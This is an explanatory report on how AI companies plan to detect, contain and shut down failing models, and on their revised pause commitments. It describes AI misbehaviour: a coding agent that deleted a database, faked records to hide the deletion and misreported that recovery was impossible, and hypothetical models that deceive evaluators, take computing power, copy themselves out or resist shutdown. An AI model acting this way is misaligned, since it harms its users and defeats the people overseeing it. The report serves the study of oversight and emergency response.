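# Contingency plans of frontier AI developers for AI failures, and how outsiders assess them

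## What a contingency plan for AI failure contains

A contingency plan is what a company that builds advanced AI has decided in advance to do if its preventive safeguards fail. The failure could be a model working against the people running it, theft of the model, or a customer using it to cause serious harm. Several of the largest AI companies have published policies on severe risks, but outsiders see only part of the preparation behind them. How well someone can judge whether a plan would work in an emergency therefore depends largely on what evidence they can see and how much it proves.

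### The companies and their models

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These models are networks of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers train a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage of a training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model for particular uses.

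Training produces a set of files holding the model weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. In an emergency, the developer can cut off customers who use the model through its own servers, but it can't switch off a copy on someone else's.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before release. Increasingly, the model is an agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a computer's controls to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage, and that outsiders know especially little about the systems companies run internally.

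### Prevention and contingency

An office building has fire doors to hold back smoke and flames, and an evacuation plan that settles who sounds the alarm, which stairs people take, where they gather and who may let them back in. Inspecting the doors doesn't show whether the staff know the way out, so buildings also hold drills.

To prevent failures or limit their damage, AI developers test systems before release, filter out dangerous answers, and restrict what an agent can access. Most of the research concerns these safeguards. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little work on what to do after a loss of control, the usual term for when an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Researchers distinguish degrees of loss of control.

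### The parts of a plan

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest early description of how developers could respond when a deployed model fails. It borrows from cybersecurity, where companies have long had procedures for noticing, classifying, stopping, investigating and reporting incidents. The proposal is for developers whose customers reach a model through an interface that the developer controls, but most of it also applies to other cases.

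A plan starts with a trigger, an observation chosen in advance that sets the response in motion. In one example from *Deployment corrections*, the trigger is evidence that someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The planned response is to hold an emergency meeting, restrict the model to safety-critical customers, and move everyone else back to an older model until the company has fixed the problem. Without an agreed trigger, staff have to argue about whether they face an emergency while it is happening. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation across the companies' published policies.

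A plan's triggers are useful only if someone notices when they are met. Developers can monitor a model's inputs and outputs, repeat their safety tests after release, and collect user complaints and press reports. Alarms are hard to calibrate because staff learn to ignore those that go off too easily, and if an alarm automatically restricts the model, every false alarm also cuts off paying customers.

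A contingency plan also sets out who has authority to act, which O'Brien and colleagues illustrate with an invented case. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's answers become unrelated to the questions. This exceeds an automatic limit of 3% unsatisfactory answers, which closes access for all but a short list of essential customers, who continue to get strange answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service, but it doesn't know who or how, and both the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team's leader consults the written playbook, decides that the danger justifies an emergency shutdown without further permission, alerts contacts in government and at the firms supplying computing power, and starts the shutdown. Later tests trace the hack to the model itself, which had been taking computing power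 without permission.

The example works because, long before that night, the company had allowed a machine to make the first cut, where waiting for a person would have been too slow, and had told the team's leader that they could make the second. Companies could give even more people the power to stop a system. On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull a cord to halt the work, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest this as one model for AI companies.

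The plan also needs a range of actions, since a company whose only option is total shutdown will hesitate to use it. *Deployment corrections* lists five kinds:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering certain capabilities
- forbidding certain uses
- shutting the model down, which can mean withdrawing it from the market, cutting the power or destroying the files

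The developer needs to take other steps with a model working inside the company, such as revoking an agent's permissions, stopping its job or disconnecting its machines. The containment plan is the part of the contingency plan that covers how to restrict or shut down a model caught acting against its operators.

Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had built a business on either. A hospital or power company that relies on a model needs a fallback arranged in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Otherwise the developer has to decide during the failure whether running the model or withdrawing it would do more harm.

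The people to notify include government agencies, customers (the safety-critical ones first) and other developers, whose models may share the fault. The last part of the plan sets the conditions for restarting. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with extensive tests that ideally involve outsiders. They also advise developers to write exceptions into service contracts, so that they don't restore a dangerous model early to keep a promise of uninterrupted service. Gruetzemacher adds that if a company relaxes containment before it has removed the threat, it faces the original problem again.

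### Three failures, and what each does to the plan

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a powerful model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. A company's plan has to cover the same emergencies, and each tests a different part of the plan.

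When a model acts against its operators, the response is most likely to fail at detection. In the scenario that Wasil and colleagues wrote, the model mostly behaves like a helpful assistant, and its evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) assumes, more pessimistically, that people could identify the danger only after containment had become difficult or impossible. If that is right, a plan that waits for certainty will come too late, so containment has to be triggered by earlier, more ambiguous signs.

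Theft of model weights is a good trigger for a contingency plan, but it leaves the company with few useful actions. Blocking accounts and withdrawing the model don't stop a thief who already has a copy. Wasil and colleagues warn that a theft could also seriously weaken the government's ability to respond, so they want protection against theft in place before anyone builds a sufficiently capable model. The contingency plan can still aim to catch the copying while it is under way and, if that fails, to tell the authorities quickly. A developer that publishes its weights on purpose also can't stop people from using them by blocking accounts or withdrawing the model.

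A developer keeps the most control when the failure is misuse by a customer, because the customer still depends on the developer's servers. But closing the customer's account can come too late. If the customer has already circulated a dangerous design, O'Brien and colleagues consider containment of that incident to have failed, though tighter restrictions may still prevent the next one.

Planning for the political aftermath of an AI failure is easy to confuse with planning to contain the failure. Curi (2026), in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The scenarios involved public and political revolt, and the planning focused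 mainly on educating members of Congress. Anthropic declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" covering a range of scenarios, which leaves open whether anyone practises stopping a model. A company might reasonably want both kinds of plan, but a plan for the political aftermath does not limit the harm, and evidence that a company has one kind is not evidence that it has the other.

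### How safety frameworks arose

The documents that outsiders can read are mostly safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. The main elements of a framework are its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is a model's ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

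The UK government took up the idea within weeks. Before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it asked companies to publish their safety policies, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out what a good policy might contain. Several of the document's voluntary measures belong in a contingency plan. Companies could prepare to pause training or reduce access to a model, name the individuals accountable for key decisions, and report incidents and near misses to the authorities. The document uses the phrase "contingency plans" only for plans to reduce the effect of a pause on customers.

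In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, went further and signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which were also voluntary. The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds, and to describe the "explicit processes they intend to follow" if a model reached one. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. This is one form of pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying under stated conditions.

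By August 2024 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had detailed frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one by December 2025 and sorted the contents into nine shared elements. These include thresholds, security for model weights, the timing of tests, and conditions for halting deployment (in nine of the twelve policies) and development (in eight). Incident response is not among them, though a company may keep its procedures in another document. The omission fits the frameworks' focus on thresholds, where the natural response to a test finding that a model has become dangerous is to add safeguards before going on. A contingency plan covers what to do when something goes wrong despite the safeguards.

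### Why outsiders find the plans hard to judge

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to outside assessment, and the companies have some good reasons for it. A public list of alarms would help a thief avoid them. At Seoul, the UK and Republic of Korea governments allowed signatories to withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information disproportionately to the benefit. Signatories should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. But this exception can hide an empty plan as well as a careful one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because little information was public and no standard external audit existed.

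O'Brien and colleagues point out that catastrophic AI risks have no direct precedents, so developers can't refine their plans over years of practice. Fire services, by comparison, have thousands of fires to learn from. Smaller AI incidents only partly make up for the lack of precedents. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) considers an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 and concludes that stopping it "offers no assurance" about control of more capable systems. That seems right, but outsiders would still learn something if a company handled a small incident badly.

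A test also cannot fully substitute for a real emergency, because staff usually know when they are in a drill. A model may also recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

Outsiders have six kinds of evidence about these plans. Published documents can show which parts of a plan exist on paper. Scorecards compare those documents across companies, and one of them, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a developer's staff, systems or unpublished records, can check some of what the documents leave out, within limits the company sets. Tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their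 decisions in an invented crisis, can expose confusion over who is in charge. Real incidents test people and systems together on an unplanned problem. Legal disclosures add what companies must tell officials or investors, including information they might have preferred to keep private.

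## What researchers say a working plan would need

There have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, so the nearest thing outsiders have to a standard for judging a company's contingency plan is a group of proposals, most published since 2025, on how to recognise a loss of control, how fast to respond and whom to involve. The proposals are largely theoretical, and researchers still disagree about what counts as losing control.

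### Degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to clarify the definition of loss of control. It was published by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models can deceive people and evade safety tests. The playbook compares two influential definitions and finds that they cover very different events. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, taken literally, could include a model that cheats on a test. The definition in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which seemed to rule out any failure of the AI products then on the market. A company and a regulator using different definitions could disagree about whether an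 emergency had begun.

To find out what researchers usually have in mind, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rated the 12 on severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started). They ended up with three degrees:

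- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. For example, a coding agent deletes a company's database although its user had told it to change nothing.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
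- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The line between bounded and strict loss of control is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They don't regard either line as exact. All 12 scenarios were above the $1.4 billion line, with eight classed as bounded and four as strict, and the least damaging cost about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that deviations shouldn't count as loss of control.

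Twelve scenarios are weak evidence for that, especially since people who write about AI catastrophes tend to choose large ones. Stix and colleagues also had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both scales. Their ratings therefore can't distinguish a brief, devastating event from a milder one that lasts for months, though the two need very different plans. A dollar figure wouldn't work as a trigger either, because nobody knows the full cost until after the incident.

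The degrees of loss of control are more useful for deciding in advance how large a response to prepare. Apollo Research warns that confusing them could lead people to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises. By definition, no plan can contain a strict loss of control, so planning has to concentrate on catching failures earlier. That can be hard because control may slip away gradually, which Stix and colleagues call a "creeping problem". They accept that some deviations may be early signs of something worse. A company therefore needs a way to tell when a small failure is growing, even if it doesn't call that failure a loss of control.

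### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet agree on which abilities, at what level, would let a model cause a loss of control. They therefore advise limiting three things outside the model that people can already change.

Deployment context is a system's job and the setting it works in. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps to select targets. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, which puts developers' own use of their models among the riskiest. Affordances are the means a system has to affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to open cloud computing accounts. Permissions are what people authorise it to do with those means. For example, a system with access to a social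 media site might have permission to read posts but not publish them.

Researchers advise giving a system only the access its task requires and working out in advance how a failure could spread to connected systems. In a few cases, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, Stix and colleagues would rule out deployment whatever the benefits.

Limits on an agent's access are mostly a form of prevention, but they also affect how much a containment plan has to undo. If an agent could only read files on one machine, responders can disconnect that machine, but if it could open cloud accounts, they first have to find out which ones it opened. An outside assessor could reasonably ask whether a company keeps an up-to-date list of what each of its agents can access, and how quickly it can withdraw that access.

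Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken over time. Restricting a system makes it less useful, so companies and governments will face pressure to grant more access as models improve. More advanced systems might also persuade people to loosen the limits, or find ways around them. Eventually, they argue, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access that one malfunction could cause a loss of control. They put no probability on any particular scenario, and their argument depends heavily on commercial and strategic pressure prevailing. If they are right, prevention won't be enough. They call for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans" but leave the design to others.

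### Warning signs and levels

A plan needs signs that people can observe before the damage is done. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method that US intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts first agree on indicators, which are things a dangerous system might do. An indication is documented evidence that a system has actually done one of them. The seven proposed indicators are:

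- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

The scheme then combines the evidence into warning levels:

| Level | What people have observed |
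|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, measurable harm, concealment, and three or more indicators in one case |
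| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, and harm at scale |

The scheme also marks a point past which people can no longer restore the systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on today's level, but their evidence seems to rule out the lowest two. In 2025 a coding assistant in real use deleted a live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and wrongly told its user that the database couldn't be restored, which delayed the recovery. This appears to be the incident that Stix and colleagues class as a mere deviation. Both descriptions are reasonable. The damage was limited, but concealment is worth investigating even in a small incident because a more capable system might conceal something more dangerous.

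The levels are incomplete as a standard for company plans. They describe AI systems in general rather than one developer's models, and staff could argue for hours about whether incidents are "isolated" or "widespread". They also aren't matched to responses, so a company would have to add who acts at each level and what they do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge deeper problems. A loss of control could happen in a way nobody predicted, dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and an AI system may act faster than people can respond. They recommend continuous monitoring after release, since one-off tests will miss later changes in behaviour.

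Outsiders have little independent evidence about how well the monitoring works. Somani and colleagues found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by third parties.

### Where the time goes

How long a failing system can do damage depends on how quickly people notice the failure, decide what to do and carry out the decision:

exposure time = detection time + decision time + halt time

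Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company takes 10 hours to notice that an agent is misbehaving, 1 hour to decide to stop it and 1 minute to stop it. Halving the detection time would cut the 661-minute total by 300 minutes, or about 45%. Letting a machine make the decision immediately would save 60 minutes (about 9%), and making the halt instantaneous would save 1 minute (about 0.15%).

If damage builds up at a steady rate, these percentages are also the share of damage avoided. If it accelerates, early detection prevents an even larger share. For example, if the rate of damage doubles every two hours, so that total damage after *t* hours is proportional to 2^(*t*/2) − 1, halving the detection time prevents about 84% of the damage, while an instant halt still prevents less than 1%.

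The time it takes to halt an agent matters more when detection is fast. If an automatic monitor catches the problem in one minute and cuts off the agent without asking anyone, a one-minute halt accounts for half of the exposure. Shorter exposure may also fail to prevent the worst harm if that harm comes from a single irreversible act. If the agent copies its weights to an outside server in the first hour, cutting detection time from 10 hours to 5 doesn't prevent the theft.

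A company's claim that it can shut down a model within seconds is weak evidence about its plan unless the company also says how long it would take to detect a failure and decide to act. Drills can measure decision and shutdown times fairly well, but detection is harder to rehearse because staff who expect a drill are already looking for trouble. Real incidents, such as those of 2026, are better evidence of how quickly a company detects failures.

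Decisions can also take longer than planners expect. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises simulated a meeting of senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One key need that emerged was to work out who or what was behind the attack. A company could face a similar delay if it can't tell whether its model, a customer or an intruder is responsible.

### Who should pull the switch

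Gruetzemacher suggests different ways of deciding for accidents and for AI systems that are working against people. An accident might involve many AI agents reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow. Such accidents require circuit breakers that trip automatically, like the rules that pause stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. The circuit breakers should also disconnect the AI system if they themselves stop working.

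Gruetzemacher prefers a series of increasingly severe measures against a system that is actively resisting. People at progressively higher levels of authority would approve each measure and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Responders may not know which kind of incident they have, and Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how they would find out, because it leaves out detection and verification. One sensible compromise is to have a machine respond first and a person decide on the full shutdown, as in O'Brien and colleagues' overnight example.

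Developers also cannot contain every AI failure alone. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of containment covers measures that affect at most a single data centre, which a developer could usually carry out without help. Anything larger, such as disconnecting parts of a national network, requires help from governments and other companies.

### Learning from other emergencies

Countries already have systems for coordinating that kind of response. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidance that applies these phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

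*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China require leading developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks. An existing emergency system has the advantage that responsibilities are already clear and officials know how to mobilise resources. But the paper's main proposal covers only prevention and monitoring, although an earlier version was called *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Zhang and colleagues compare this focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Everything else is left to rules that, by their account, mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

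The four phases are still a useful checklist outside China. A developer that publishes thresholds and tests has covered the first two phases, so an assessor should ask how it would respond and recover.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI governance is built on the assumption that people will keep control, with too little planning for what happens if they don't. Mengesha grants that the main developers' frameworks have clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But they lack a plan for coordinating with cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments. In a crisis, these organisations might be discussing the most important decisions for the first time, without knowing how the others would react.

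Mengesha's explanation is mostly about incentives. A company that slows its work or pays for standby capacity bears the cost, while everyone benefits. Vague plans also leave managers more freedom in dealing with competitors and regulators. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments modelled on climate change, players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

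Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Participants could also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set for acting were met.

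A registry of filed plans would give outsiders much better evidence than most of what they have now, because the plans would be dated and comparable. The public might see only the scenarios, though, since Mengesha allows for restricting the plans to the authority and the organisations involved. A filed plan could still fail in practice, and nobody has tested the registry.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers hold regular training exercises and that governments set up disclosure channels and protections for employees who report problems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes incident response among its international research priorities.

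### The limits of shutdown

Even a well-rehearsed shutdown doesn't stop stolen or openly released copies of a model. Somani and colleagues add that people can modify and use open models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

Once a rogue system has spread around the world, the remaining options are drastic. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to counter the rogue system. No company could responsibly include the first two in its own plan. Gruetzemacher reports that Vermeer considers a complete internet shutdown particularly difficult, and doubts that the tools could work without being about as unconstrained as the rogue system.

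A more practical response is to make copies less dangerous. A copy still needs computing power, electricity and network access to do large-scale harm, so Gruetzemacher wants critical infrastructure to have physical controls that nobody can override through software. Shutting down the developer's own copy still helps, because it removes one source of harm while other parties deal with the rest. For open models, the developer has to do much of its contingency planning before release, when it can still decide not to publish the weights.

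Shutdown can also hurt the people who depend on a system. Cutting off one agent may only delay some work, but disconnecting networks for days could disrupt food and medical supplies, and cutting the power could kill people who rely on life support. Gruetzemacher proposes that a measure is justified only when the damage from the AI failure is at least roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. Preparing backups for food, medicine and power would reduce the damage from a shutdown and make leaders more willing to act when they had to.

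Taken literally, that rule could make responders wait too long. If the damage is growing quickly, much worse harm may already be unavoidable by the time it equals the damage a shutdown would cause. It makes more sense to compare the harm from shutting down with the harm still to come, though responders would have to estimate that future harm with poor information.

Fixed triggers catch only the failures someone thought of. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself to an outside system but fails to make itself more capable. Staff would have to decide how serious this was, and according to Mengesha, current frameworks have no explicit trigger or response for it. Other cases don't fit a single category, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

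Adding more triggers helps only up to a point, because each one needs maintenance and can raise false alarms. Mengesha instead recommends testing plans against many possible futures to find out where they fail, and revising them after every drill or incident. A plan can also give a named person on every shift the authority to restrict a model when something looks dangerous but matches no trigger.

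## Promises to pause, and how they have changed

AI companies' oldest published backup plan is the pause commitment, a promise to halt training or deployment until safeguards catch up with a model's abilities. A pause keeps a company from adding to a danger it can't yet handle, and outsiders can hold the company to its promise if it is clear when the promise applies. Companies have loosened these promises since 2023, and the change at Anthropic is the best documented.

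### Anthropic's original promise

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on September 19, 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central sentence, which states that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outruns its safety procedures. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the promise to pause covered deployment as well as development and remained in every version up to 2.2.

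In the first version, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that this clause was gone by version 2.1, of March 2025, and that none of the four other companies' frameworks they reviewed had anything like it. The loss is important because a company that stops training still has to pay its staff and its computing bills, so one that hasn't prepared for a pause has a strong reason to decide that it doesn't need one.

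Anthropic also kept its promise but changed the conditions around it. Under version 2.0, of October 2024, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically and instead led to more testing. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Under version 2.2, of May 14, 2025, the third safety level no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic activated that level the same month.

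Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For instance, it said that the biological threats behind the third level depended on large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which a few dishonest employees were unlikely to cause. That may well be right, but a company that requires weaker safeguards also weakens its promise to pause, because it is less likely to fall short of them and have to pause.

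### The February 2026 rewrite

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble showing that its models were below one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research. On February 10 it said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. On February 24 it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

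The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic has replaced its general promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards with published safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and regular reports on the risks of its models.

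Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. RAND had described its highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible", and likely to require help from national security agencies.

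Anthropic noted that it could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet. It deserves some credit for openly changing the promise instead.

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected this situation, which it said "has not yet arisen".

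Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
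| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case. It also concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in, and outsiders will usually know even less.

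Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead with a model. If their case rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also approve. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning before a commitment is dropped.

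### What the other companies promised

In its first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, and to stop developing one that still posed a "critical" risk. The April 2025 version required sufficient safeguards before release for a model with high capability, and during development too for one with critical capability. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, although it promised to disclose any such change publicly. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, on the advice of an internal safety group.

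In August 2026 OpenAI faced the situation the rule was meant for. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical threshold. OpenAI slowed the release and paused some other work. It also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The old threshold therefore had some effect, but OpenAI was revising it at the same time.

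Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version focused on release. A model that reached a threshold could go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" had judged the safety argument adequate, but training could continue in the meantime. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

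Meta's February 2025 framework appeared stricter. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical level and would not release one that reached the high level. But a model was critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own was not critical. Competitors' actions could therefore release Meta from its promise to stop development, even without a clause about competitors.

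In the summer of 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that all four companies had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the panel as calling this "moving the goalposts". The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but readers can check this conclusion by comparing the old and new texts.

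### The case against revising a promise

A company gives up almost nothing by promising to pause when its models are far from the threshold. The promise becomes valuable to everyone else when the threshold is near and stopping would be expensive. If the company can rewrite the promise then, outsiders have learned little from it about what the company will do in an emergency.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the rewrite, complains more narrowly that Anthropic employees had told them the company might revise the policy as it learned more, but never that its commitments depended on rivals adopting similar ones. The commenter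 argues that Anthropic could have written this condition into the policy if it had been the idea all along.

The person who led the rewrite answers part of this in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They say that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. But they also accept that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

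Anthropic probably didn't break the letter of its policy by changing it, but that is little help to someone who relied on the promise. If a company's strongest commitment comes with a right to withdraw it, outsiders have to judge how likely the company is to use that right, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### Whether one company should pause alone

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is sound only if a pause would increase the risk from rivals by more than it reduces the risk from the company that pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-month pause cuts the chance of a catastrophe from the careful company's own models from 4% to 1%. The pause is still worthwhile if it adds 2 percentage points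 to the risk from less careful rivals, but it makes things worse if it adds 5.

Nobody has measured either number. The company making the estimate also profits from continuing, and every developer can tell itself that its rivals are less careful. If they all reason this way, none will stop, even if each would prefer that they all did.

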